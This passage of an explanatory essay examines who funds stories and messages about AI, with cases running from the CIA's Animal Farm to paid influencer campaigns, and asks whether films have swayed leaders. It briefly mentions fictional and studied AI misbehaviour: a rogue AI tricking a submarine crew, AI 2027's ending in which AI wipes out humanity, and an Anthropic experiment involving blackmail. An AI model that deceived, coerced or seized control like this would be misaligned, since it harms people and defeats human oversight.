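Exposure can also harm the backer's other work, such as its research reports or the next film it supports. If this harm is worth *c* on the same scale, it is added to the bottom of the fraction, giving (g − l) / (g + h + c). The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

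| Assumption | g | l | Effect on opinion after exposure | c | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 20% |
| Exposure also harms other work | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Disclosure costs very little | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.20 | 0 | 4% |
| Half of the story's effect survives exposure | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.15 | 0 | 67% |
| Half survives, but other work suffers | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.15 | 0.35 | 20% |

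No experiment has measured all of these quantities for the same story. Frazer and colleagues' results suggest that being open about a story's purpose does little to weaken its effect, which would make concealment unwise at almost any risk of exposure. Green and Donahue's readers kept their new beliefs after learning of the deception, which favours concealment. If that is typical, a backer who cares only about changing one belief has little to fear from being caught. The argument for disclosure then depends mainly on the damage to the backer's reputation and to other people working on the same problem, which researchers have measured least. This calculation also leaves out the audience's interests, since people may want to know who is trying to influence them even if knowing wouldn't change their minds.

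A backer who funds several stories runs a greater risk than the chance for each one suggests. With ten films and an independent 5% chance of exposure for each, the chance that at least one comes out is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The chances aren't really independent either, because a reporter who finds one hidden payment will probably start looking for others.

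## What followed when hidden backers of stories and messages were exposed?

Exposure has usually done little harm to the hidden backers of stories. In two well-documented cases, the US government secretly supported an animated film in the 1950s and rewarded television networks for anti-drug plots in the late 1990s. The film's backing came out too late to matter much, and exposure of the television rewards led to a quick change of procedure and a mild ruling from a regulator. Recent cases involving AI mostly concern social media posts and journalism. Nobody seems to have measured any of these audiences' beliefs before and after they learned who had paid.

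### The CIA and *Animal Farm*

George Orwell's novel *Animal Farm* (1945) is a satire of the Soviet Union. Farm animals drive out their human owner, and the pigs who take charge become tyrants. In the last scene, the other animals watch the pigs and the neighbouring farmers through a window and can no longer tell them apart.

After Orwell died in 1950, a covert branch of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) arranged to obtain the film rights to *Animal Farm* from his widow and financed an animated version through an American producer, Louis de Rochemont. The British studio Halas and Batchelor made the film, apparently without knowing where the money came from.

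The backers pressed for changes to the script, and the 1954 film of Animal Farm ends differently from the book. The human farmers are missing from the last scene, and the animals rise up again and overthrow the pigs. This removed Orwell's suggestion that the communist rulers had become just like the capitalists they replaced. It also made a second revolution look possible, which suited an intelligence agency that wanted people to resist communism. Readers of the book could see that the ending had changed, but they couldn't know that the agency had an interest in the change.

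The secret lasted about 20 years. E. Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer who went to prison over the Watergate burglary, described the operation in a 1974 memoir, and historians later filled in the details from archives. By then the film had long since left cinemas. Teachers kept showing it, and critics now often discuss the ending as propaganda. No one knows whether any viewer thought differently about communism after learning of the CIA's role.

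### Anti-drug plots on American television

In 1997 Congress approved an anti-drug advertising campaign that was expected to cost about $1 billion over five years. Networks that sold advertising time to the government had to give it an equal amount free. When demand for advertising rose, the networks wanted the free time back to sell. The White House Office of National Drug Control Policy agreed to accept programmes with anti-drug messages instead.

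As an invented example, suppose a network owed the government $1 million of free airtime, and officials valued an anti-drug episode at $400,000. The network would then owe only $600,000 and could sell the other $400,000 of airtime. The government didn't have to pay the writers, and viewers saw no sign that it had an interest in the plot.

The journalist Daniel Forbes exposed the arrangement in the online magazine *Salon* in January 2000. Officials had looked at scripts or recordings of several popular series, sometimes before broadcast. In the sitcom *Smart Guy*, two young people using drugs at a party were originally cool and popular. After the office commented, the writers turned them into losers and moved them to a utility room.

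The drug office and the networks replied that the writers had kept control of their programmes. But within about a week, the office said it would stop reviewing episodes before they aired. In December 2000, staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, concluded that the networks should have named the office as a sponsor, but imposed no fine.

This exposure had more practical effect than Hunt's memoir, probably because the programmes and the arrangement were both still running. Its effect on viewers is unknown. A government-commissioned evaluation later found no evidence that the campaign as a whole had reduced cannabis use among young people, but it mainly concerned the advertisements and didn't measure the effect of the plots separately.

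### Google's films about AI

Google has been open about paying for fiction about AI. In 2025, it announced in *A short film program to explore AI on screen* that it would commission short films over 18 months with Range Media Partners, a Hollywood management and production company, and that it hoped to turn some of them into features. Its stated purpose was to "explore and showcase the ways we want to coexist with this technology".

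The first film, *Sweetwater*, stars Michael Keaton as a man who visits his childhood home and meets a hologram of his late celebrity mother. Google's *AI on Screen premiere* presents it as a way to start conversations about "generative ghosts", or AI copies of dead people. The second, *Lucid*, is about a couple who try to escape their lives with a device for sharing dreams.

Naming the sponsor didn't prevent accusations of propaganda. Newcombe, in *Google Is Getting Into the Movie Business to Produce Pro-Tech Propaganda*, pointed out that Mira Lane, a Google executive involved in the programme, describes part of the job on LinkedIn as combating "a deluge of dystopian narratives". In *Google's AI Oscar-Bait Is Not the Only Place*, Book and Film Globe's reviewer called *Sweetwater* "AI agitprop", but also described a sentimental family story, "not bad by any means", in which the AI is largely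 a narrative device. The reviewer's suspicion seems to come more from the sponsor than from the plot.

Few other people had the chance to react. The film had a limited number of screenings in December 2025, mainly for Oscar voters, and no planned streaming release. It didn't make the Oscar shortlist.

Newcombe reports that 100 Zeros, a film venture that Google runs with Range, put marketing money into the 2024 horror film *Cuckoo*. The 100 Zeros logo appeared in the opening credits, but Google sought no publicity, and a viewer could read the logo without knowing that it belonged to Google. *Cuckoo* isn't about AI, so this is an obscure disclosure rather than a hidden campaign about AI.

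### A prize for hopeful science fiction

The Future Vision XPRIZE, which opened in March 2026, has a more explicit aim. Peter Diamandis founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs competitions for new technology. He complained in Observer's *XPrize’s Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood’s Dystopian Narrative* (2026) that Hollywood's films of the last couple of decades were all dystopian, and argued that optimism was essential to steer public attitudes to AI away from fear. Maynard's count, in which about a third of AI films are dystopian, doesn't support the complaint, but Diamandis was open about his motive.

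Entrants submitted a three-minute short film or trailer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explained in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers who portray AI* that the winner would get $100,000 in cash and $2.5 million towards a full-length film. The organisers named their sponsors in XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, which lists Google, Range and Salesforce, along with several individual donors. XPRIZE (2026) also announced the four judges, including Google's Mira Lane. Anyone who read the announcement could therefore know that an executive of a sponsor with a large AI business helped to choose the winner.

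The winner was *The Gifted*. According to the film's page on Republic, which invites the public to invest, it is about an 11-year-old who rebuilds his dead mother as an AI. She also begins to look after strangers, at one point turning every traffic light green so that a dying woman can get help. The government decides she is the greatest threat it has ever faced and comes after her.

The plot could still change, but as it stands, a viewer might reasonably conclude that the danger comes from officials who want to control AI. The prize's donors include Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in technology companies. That isn't evidence that Horowitz influenced the story, which a writer could easily have come up with alone. But someone who sees the finished film may not know about the competition.

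The writer Daniel Pinchbeck called the XPRIZE competition essentially marketing for technology and AI at a time of growing discontent. XPRIZE also had to respond to complaints, which were about the judging and the content of some entries rather than hidden money, and it removed videos from its YouTube playlist.

### Paid posts about American AI

Horowitz is also connected to a much less open campaign. He, the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that an offshoot, Build American AI, had launched to run advertisements for federal instead of state regulation.

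In spring 2026 *WIRED* reported that Build American AI was also paying influencers. The payments came to light because the marketing agency running the campaign invited Taylor Lorenz, the journalist who wrote the article, to take part. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, influencers first mixed praise for American AI into posts about family routines and productivity, and the agencies then asked for warnings about China. Some creators refused because they didn't want to turn lifestyle posts into political messages.

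The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group critical of the industry, quotes parts of the *WIRED* article. One offer was $5,000 for a single TikTok video. The sample text began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", then described the speaker's worries about their children and about jobs. The agency was in effect supplying a personal story of a parent discovering a danger to people who might never have had that experience.

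Two of the influencers, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't name the advertiser, so their followers couldn't tell that a political group with an interest in AI regulation had paid for them. Knowing who paid matters more for judging the message than knowing that somebody did.

The press release's headline is unreliable. It says that OpenAI and Palantir, a data analysis company, funded the network, but FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed* reports that both companies deny it. Brockman's support doesn't make OpenAI a donor, and critics who treat his support as the company's make it easier for the industry to dismiss the rest of the story, which is well supported.

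### Following the links

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and is concerned about safety, published a larger investigation in November 2026. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that over 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some articles defended selling Nvidia chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers" or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke". Only three articles took a cautious view of AI.

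The evidence comes from the shortened links in these posts, which briefly sent readers to an intermediate address, mycreator.studio, before the article opened. The intermediate link contained codes for the influencer and the campaign, which would let a company count clicks and pay for them. Many of the final addresses included the tag "urban_legend". Urban Legend is an influencer marketing company that pays creators for tracked results such as clicks, according to an archived copy of its terms.

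That is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns. It is weaker evidence that any particular post was paid for, since the investigation didn't find a payment for each one, and weaker still about who ultimately paid. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, but most gave no sign of sponsorship. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* notes that nothing conclusively links Nvidia to the campaigns, though several served its interests.

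Urban Legend declined to comment. Cybernews reports that after the Midas Project contacted the company, a new intermediate address appeared, and influencers' links were using it by the next day. If the company was trying to conceal its involvement, the first effect of exposure was to make the next campaign harder to trace.

### Money from groups that warn about AI

Groups that worry about AI risk also pay for messages, usually more openly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes how ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsors YouTube videos. One sponsored video got 1.6 million views, and another, an episode of the science channel SciShow, got 1.8 million. Together they got about 425 times as many views as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026, which had just over 8,000 in total.

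Both ControlAI and Hank Green, who runs SciShow, have confirmed the payment. Green told the newspaper that viewers should hear a variety of views on AI, and that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. SciShow therefore carried ControlAI's message even though Green doubts its central claim, and viewers who trust him might want to know about that doubt as well as the payment. In September 2026 another science YouTuber, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, publicly described a refused sponsorship offer.

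Other funding supports creators without paying for a particular video. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, a topic that could include jobs as well as extinction. These programmes are public, but people who watch the videos may not have heard of them.

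Some of the people involved are moving closer to fiction. Drew Spartz, who spoke to the Berkeley fellows, has switched from covering industry news to making narrative videos, including some about how a superhuman AI might take over the world. He had already seen how much framing matters when a video about an Anthropic experiment flopped with "blackmail" in its title, then got 10 million views after he changed the word to "murder", based on a detail in the research paper.

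The fiercest dispute is about journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporting projects and places reporters in newsrooms. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) relays a report that OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a story by one of these reporters. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor.

The conflict of interest is real, though the institute is a small donor. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a grants database, records about $26 million in donations to Tarbell. The institute gave $150,000 of that, or less than 1%. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety work, gave 89%.

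The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* argues that choosing which reporters to fund is a form of editorial power, even if donors don't interfere with the writing. It acknowledges Tarbell's statement that donors have no involvement and that staff don't see stories before publication. It also concedes that funded stories carry a line naming Tarbell. But most readers won't know who Tarbell's donors are, so the line is less informative than it seems. Tarbell responded in Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that attempts to discredit its journalists showed why its funding was needed.

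*The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, by amuse, compares Tarbell to a patron who never tells painters what to paint but hires only those who already paint what the patron likes. This argument about selection is a good one, but it applies to both sides, since a competition that accepts only hopeful films about technology works the same way. Jordan Schachtel, who wrote the Dossier article, also advises Innovation Council Action, a group on the industry's side of the debate. Model Republic found that some of the influencer campaigns it traced had promoted Schachtel's articles, but it didn't establish that the Dossier article was one of them or that he knew about any payments.

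The dispute hasn't stopped the funding. In October 2026, Tani (2026) reported Tarbell's plans in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, and the first grants went to two projects at the public broadcaster NPR. One, a video podcast called *Machine Gods*, received $480,000, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.

### Has anyone secretly paid for a novel or film about AI?

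No AI novel or film is publicly known to have had a secret sponsor. Google and XPRIZE named their sponsors, and the concealed or poorly labelled cases involved posts and articles. The lack of known cases is not strong evidence that there are none. The Midas Project could trace influencers because their links recorded clicks, and a novel has no such links. The sponsorship of the *Animal Farm* film stayed secret for two decades, even though an intelligence agency, a producer and a film studio were involved.

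It is also unclear how exposure affected beliefs in the AI cases. Reporters have described criticism, denials and a new web address, but nobody seems to have surveyed the influencers' followers before and after the news came out. A follower might have stopped trusting the influencer but still believed that China is about to overtake the United States, much as Green and Donahue's readers kept their beliefs.

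### What US law requires

Two sets of federal rules cover most sponsored messages. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) endorsement guidelines, people who recommend a product must clearly disclose any connection to the seller, such as payment, that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much the audience trusts the recommendation.

These guidelines fit posts about AI policy badly because they rely on the audience seeing what an advertisement is selling and working out who benefits. The word "ad" is usually enough on a video about running shoes, because the shoes are in the picture, but on a video about beating China it doesn't identify anyone. The guidelines' definition of a "product" includes companies and industries, so the FTC could argue that praise for American AI is an endorsement. But it's unclear whether the FTC would win, because courts protect arguments about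 public policy much more strongly than commercial advertising. Federal election rules also generally don't require influencers to reveal that a political group has paid them.

Broadcasting law is stricter. A station that receives money or anything else of value for airing something has to say so and name the sponsor. Anyone who pays a producer to put material into a programme has to tell the station. The networks broke this law when they accepted credits for anti-drug plots, because relief from a debt is something of value. On political subjects and controversial public issues, a station may have to name the sponsor even if the sponsor only supplied a film free of charge to get it aired.

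But the FCC waives its rule for feature films made mainly for cinemas, so a station could broadcast the 1954 *Animal Farm* without mentioning the CIA. No comparable federal rule covers novels, and broadcasting rules don't extend to films on streaming services. In 2005 FTC staff rejected a request to require on-screen notices for product placements on television, partly because simply showing a product in a scene involves few factual claims about it.

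| Where the message appears | Does the backer's role generally have to be disclosed? |
|---|---|
| Influencer's post about a product | Yes |
| Influencer's post about AI policy | Unclear, often no |
| Drama made for broadcast television | Yes, if somebody paid to include the material |
| Cinema film, including when a station later broadcasts it | No |
| Film made for streaming | No, unless it amounts to an advertisement |
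| Novel | No, unless it amounts to an advertisement |

Governments face extra limits. Agents of foreign governments must label political material they distribute in the United States. Congress also forbids federal agencies to fund propaganda it hasn't authorised, and its auditors treat hidden government authorship as a violation. In 2005 the auditors found that the drug policy office had broken this rule with ready-made television news reports that didn't identify their source. A private company that secretly paid for an AI thriller would face neither restriction.

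### Should a film or novel have to name its backers?

The main argument for disclosure is that people can't allow for a motive they don't know about. This matters more for stories than for essays. If a company secretly pays for an essay against AI regulation, readers can still check its evidence and reasoning. A film in which the government hunts a kind AI contains no argument to check. It might be the writer's own idea or an investor's case against regulation, and viewers can't tell which from the plot.

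Some of the experiments on sponsored content and labelled fiction suggest that most people don't notice disclosures, and that those who do may be persuaded anyway. Disclosure can still be useful, because a reviewer or a rival campaigner may read the credits and tell others. It also protects storytellers who have no hidden backer, because if secret payments became common, people would have good reason to suspect every film about AI.

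The first argument against a legal requirement is that it could restrict free expression. The US Supreme Court recognised films as protected speech in 1952, and in 1995 it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because of the long tradition of anonymous and pseudonymous writing. The court has been more willing to accept disclosure rules for election advertising, which it upheld in 2010. A novel about a dangerous machine is much closer to the leaflet than to a campaign advertisement, so a law forcing it to carry a political label would probably face a serious legal challenge.

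Secrecy can also protect people. In 1958 the CIA secretly had Boris Pasternak's novel *Doctor Zhivago* printed in Russian because the Soviet Union had banned it. The agency was distributing the book as propaganda to embarrass the Soviet government, though Pasternak had written it for his own reasons. Printing the CIA's name on the cover would have put readers in danger.

A disclosure rule would also have to define who counts as a backer. A film may have dozens of investors, a tax credit and a grant from an arts council. The US Defense Department lends aircraft and ships to film-makers if it can review the script, and the credits usually thank the department without saying what changes it requested. A rule that covered every source of support would produce long lists that few people would read, and might deter donors who never wanted any influence.

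A narrower rule would cover only backers who pay for particular content or get a say over the script. It would have covered the CIA's *Animal Farm* and the anti-drug plots, and it would exempt most grants. It would miss backers who choose stories they already like, as XPRIZE, Tarbell and the Future of Life Institute's television contest do. For these backers, a public list of donors and selection criteria would be more informative than a label on each work, and it wouldn't require a court or regulator to decide what a story means.

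## Have stories swayed the people who decide about AI?

On 4 June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager dials into a military computer, thinks he has found a new game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed the first presidential directive on computer security. People who hope fiction will help with AI risk often cite this case, because a story that barely affects the average viewer could still matter a great deal if the right person sees it.

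### *WarGames* and computer security

The journalist Fred Kaplan gives the fullest account in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), which draws on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. Four days after watching *WarGames*, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress during a meeting about arms talks. He asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought.

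Vessey could answer quickly because specialists had worried about this for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network. Ware also advised the writers of *WarGames*, who doubted that anyone could reach a military computer from an ordinary phone line. He told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. Officials had mostly ignored Ware, but his warning reached the president through the film.

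Kaplan credits Reagan's question with prompting the memos and studies that led to the directive. Government papers suggest that the directive also had other causes. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a note attached to a draft of the directive, describes a working group that first met on 29 August 1983, nearly 12 weeks after Reagan's question. The group was rewriting a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and extending it to computers was new and controversial. According to later CIA notes, the agency's deputy director got the group to drop computer security, but by February 1984 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had put it back.

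The NSA had its own reasons to act on computer security. The Defense Department had opened a Computer Security Center inside the agency in 1981, two years before the film. In an internal memo, the director of the NSA (1983) mentioned growing concern after recent media coverage of computer security, and *WarGames* may have contributed to that. But a group of Milwaukee teenagers had also broken into dozens of real computers that summer, and one of them later spoke to a Senate subcommittee (Associated Press, 2015). In October 1984, officials announced a Cabinet-level group, apparently the one that the directive had created. The Harvard Crimson's *Reagan Names Group To Stop Information Leaks* (1984) reported that Reagan was acting on intelligence about Soviet eavesdropping.

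So a new directive on communications was probably coming anyway. The film may have helped the NSA get computers included, since officials would have known the president was interested. But there was also a technical reason to include them. Telephone and computer systems were becoming hard to tell apart, as the final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), states at the start.

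Congress passed the first federal law against hacking in 1984, and *WarGames* also gets credit for it. But the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on an earlier bill in September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened.

The directive achieved little. It put the NSA in charge of securing private computers as well as government ones, and Congress overrode it because the law barred the agency from spying on Americans. In *Dark Territory*, Kaplan writes that the issue then disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years. When real break-ins revived it, senior officials were shocked, and some may never have heard of the directive.

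### Did *The Day After* change Reagan's mind?

*The Day After* didn't increase public support for a nuclear freeze, but many people believe it changed Reagan. Euronews (2023) calls this perhaps the film's greatest achievement. It quotes a telegram in which Reagan supposedly told the director, Nicholas Meyer, that the film had played a part in the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. Meyer also claims credit for the treaty in *Twelve Words That Changed My Life*, but he doesn't mention a telegram, which would be an odd thing to leave out. He also says Reagan signed the treaty in Iceland, but Reagan signed it in Washington.

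Reagan's diary is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he called the film very effective and said it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. On 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" by saying it showed why the government must keep doing what it was doing.

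The November entry suggests he was also thinking about a "most sobering" briefing he had just had on the plan for a nuclear war, which he had requested in October 1981. He also thought the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that somebody ought to tell them none was coming. He had announced his plan for a missile defence in March 1983, seven months before he saw the film. Overpeck, drawing on Reagan's memoirs, reports that the president later ordered faster research on this defence and still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe.

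The treaty came four years after the film, and by then Mikhail Gorbachev had become the Soviet leader. The National Security Archive (2016) traces the treaty to his January 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons, which Reagan welcomed although many of his officials dismissed it as propaganda. Perhaps the film was one of many things that made Reagan receptive. That is a much smaller claim than Meyer's, but film-makers still make the larger one. In August 2026 one of the people who made a new film about Reagan wrote in Jewish World Review that *The Day After* had shifted Reagan's view on whether a nuclear war was winnable.

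### Biden, Hancock and two thrillers

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to share the results of safety tests on their most powerful models with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he saw plenty more to worry about in the film.

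Reed's comment leaves open whether Biden was already worried before he saw the film, but when the novelist Max Harms retold the story in November 2025, he wrote that Biden "reportedly grew concerned about AI after watching" it. Reed also mentioned other influences, such as fake images of Biden and technology that can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech.

Judging by the dates, the film had little to do with the executive order. Biden joined a meeting with the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. The film opened on 12 July, and on 21 July the White House said that it was already developing an order. Biden may have signed it with more enthusiasm because of the film, but there would almost certainly have been an order anyway.

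In February 2021 Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, told the radio station LBC that he had learned from the film *Contagion* (2011) that once scientists develop a vaccine for a deadly virus, people fight over who gets it first. He said he had insisted on 100 million doses of the Oxford Covid vaccine when the initial proposal was for 30 million. A reader's comment under Harms's essay says he did so because of the film, but Hancock said the film wasn't his primary source of advice.

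His account is more useful than Reed's, because he made the decision himself and it involved a specific number. But he gave it when the vaccine programme was going well, and it made him look far-sighted. The larger order also made sense without a film. Thirty million doses would have covered only 15 million people at two doses each, while 100 million would cover 50 million, nearly every adult in the country. The United States ordered 300 million doses of the same vaccine in May 2020, and nobody seems to have attributed that order to a film.

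### Researchers who credit a novel

Some people who work on AI say fiction influenced their choice of career. The book they mention most is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction in which Harry investigates magic like a scientist. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The plot isn't about AI, but readers who liked it could go on to his other writing. Harms says the book was central to how researchers including Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász got involved in reducing existential risk.

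Harms published his essay on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In the comments, a moderator recalled a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Participants were looking for questions that would split the group in half, and the first one that did was whether they were there because of the book.

Half is a lot, but everyone at a reunion has already joined. Nobody asked the readers who finished the book and never joined. It's also unclear how many of those at the reunion would have found the group anyway, since someone who enjoys hundreds of thousands of words about scientific reasoning is quite likely to come across Yudkowsky's essays some other way. Harms himself came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical work, and he is sceptical that the novel did more than the essays to build the community around them.

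Harms says that several people in AI safety have also credited his own novel *Crystal Society*. One reader commented that the trilogy it belongs to was a major reason they became concerned. It helped them grasp a few concepts, which led them to the work of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who argues openly that advanced AI is dangerous. This testimony is more convincing than most because it explains how the change happened. It also suggests that the novels got the reader interested and Bostrom's arguments then helped persuade them.

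Elon Musk runs a company that develops AI, so he has far more power over it than most of these readers. According to Harms, Musk says that Douglas Adams helped him through a childhood crisis and that Adams and Isaac Asimov shaped his philosophy. But nobody seems to have traced a specific decision about AI to either author.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast they openly wrote as a story. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over AI research while China tries to catch up. In one ending, the company slows down and people keep control of AI. In the other, it races ahead and the AI wipes out humanity.

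In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Vance took the subject seriously, but when Douthat asked about a pause in development, he worried that China might not pause too. He had told a summit in Paris in February, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future, so there is little sign that the scenario changed his policy. As with *The Day After*, the plot can support different policies, because it is about a race with China as well as a dangerous machine.

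Harms has talked to many ordinary readers who finished *AI 2027* but would never have been motivated to read a technical paper half as long. This is an advantage of the story format, although people who finish a story may not agree with it.

### Harms on why fiction persuades

Harms is an alignment researcher, someone who works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He published his essay on the same day as his thriller *Red Heart* and said so in the essay's first lines. In the newsletter version, *Red Heart is Now Available*, he links to places to buy the novel and asks readers to review it.

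Some of his reasons resemble the theories of absorption. He says a thriller can hold someone's attention for 300 pages, and readers who would argue with an essayist don't feel the need to argue with a character. He adds that jokes and feelings spread more easily than statistics.

Harms also points to the conjunction fallacy, which is the tendency to find a detailed claim more believable than a general one that includes it. Each extra detail can only make a story less likely to be true. Suppose the plot of a takeover novel needs five things to happen, and each has a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole plot is

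0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

A reader who finds each step plausible may conclude that the whole plot is likely. This is a reason to be careful with *AI 2027* too, although a scenario can be right about the danger even if it gets the details wrong.

A novelist can also assume an answer to a disputed question. One of Harms's examples is whether some current AI models really seek power or are only playing a role. Writing a novel in which they do seek power is useful for thinking through the consequences. But people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about that assumption, and the novel is not evidence for it.

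Harms has doubts about his own examples. He grew up reading *Dune* and became a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome human limits, but he admits both could come from the same genetic disposition. Reagan once starred in a film with a weapon similar to those in his missile defence plan, but Harms concedes this may be a coincidence.

Harms also thinks that almost all of fiction's advantages work as well for falsehood as for truth. He once boldly told a high-status person at a party that Disney doesn't own Disney World, which he had picked up from a science fiction novel. The one possible exception he allows is that stories make people less defensive. But this doesn't seem to be an exception, because a less defensive reader will accept a bad idea as easily as a good one. He wants writers to correct for their own biases and point out what they are unsure about.

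### Why the anecdotes mislead

Reagan watched more than 300 films as president, and people usually cite two or three as having influenced him. People don't tell stories about the films that had no effect on him, so the well-known examples can't show how often a film influences a leader.

To find out whether films sway officials, researchers would need to know how often officials act after seeing a film about a danger, and how often similar officials act without having seen one. Anecdotes cover only those who saw the film and then acted. In an invented example, 500 officials each watch ten films about some danger, which makes 5,000 viewings. If one viewing in 500 happens to come shortly before a decision on the same subject, there will be

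5,000 / 500 = 10 anecdotes,

even if none of the films influenced anybody.

Reagan was thinking about nuclear war before he saw *The Day After*, so self-selection is a problem here as well. Retelling also makes the film seem more important, because people are more likely to repeat a story about a president watching a film than one about a working group revising a 1977 directive.

One reader of Harms's essay argued that people *understate* the influence of fiction because they want to seem serious and don't like to admit that a film changed their mind. This is plausible, and some cases have probably gone unreported. But we can't tell how many, so this doesn't strengthen the evidence from the known cases.

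*WarGames* is the best of these cases because witnesses saw Reagan bring up the film and ask a specific question about it within days. It shows that a film can get a powerful person to ask about a danger. What happened next depended on the NSA and people like Ware, who had worked on the problem for years.

### The technology villains of 2026

In autumn 2026 critics began to debate whether new films could hurt the AI industry. Waxman, in *Hollywood declares war against tech oligarchs*, counted at least six films and series critical of Silicon Valley within a few months. They include *The Social Reckoning*, about Facebook, and *Artificial*, which stars Andrew Garfield as OpenAI's Sam Altman and is due in cinemas in December. The historian Joe Street said in Marketplace's *Hollywood brings Big Tech's drama to the big screen* (2026) that films about technology bosses were young and quirky in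 the 2010s but have since turned dark.

Chow (2026) suggested in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* that dystopian films about technology could harm the tech industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood. Awards Daily's *2027 Oscar Predictions* (2026) had already forecast that Hollywood would lose its "war on AI", just as it had lost its war on Donald Trump. The *Guardian* film critic Gwilym Mumford thinks technology moguls no longer make very compelling villains, according to *Thế giới phát chán tỷ phú công nghệ độc ác*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

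If the industry becomes less popular, it will be hard to show that the films were responsible. Mother Jones' *Is Hollywood finally turning against tech oligarchs?* (2026) notes that opinion of big technology companies had fallen sharply since the 2010s. In a July poll, before most of the films came out, about seven in ten Americans said these companies and their chief executives had too much power. J.M. Tyree, a film scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *Hollywood's fresh take on Big Tech titans who went from heroes to villains*, said popular films always reflect the anxieties of the day. Film-makers also have their own grievance, because streaming has upset Hollywood's finances, and Waxman wonders whether the films are partly revenge.

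The industry has some power over which films people see. Amazon's film studio dropped *Artificial* in June 2026, shortly after Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. The timing doesn't prove that the investment was the reason, and Altman has said he didn't speak to anyone at Amazon about the film. The independent company Neon soon bought it. But rules requiring films to name their sponsors wouldn't help audiences learn about a film that a company had decided not to release.

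No official seems to have said yet that any of these films influenced a decision about AI. Even if one did, the decision might not be what people worried about existential risk would want. The villains are mostly greedy or reckless executives, so a politician who distrusts Altman after seeing *Artificial* might conclude that OpenAI needs a better boss, not that the technology is dangerous.
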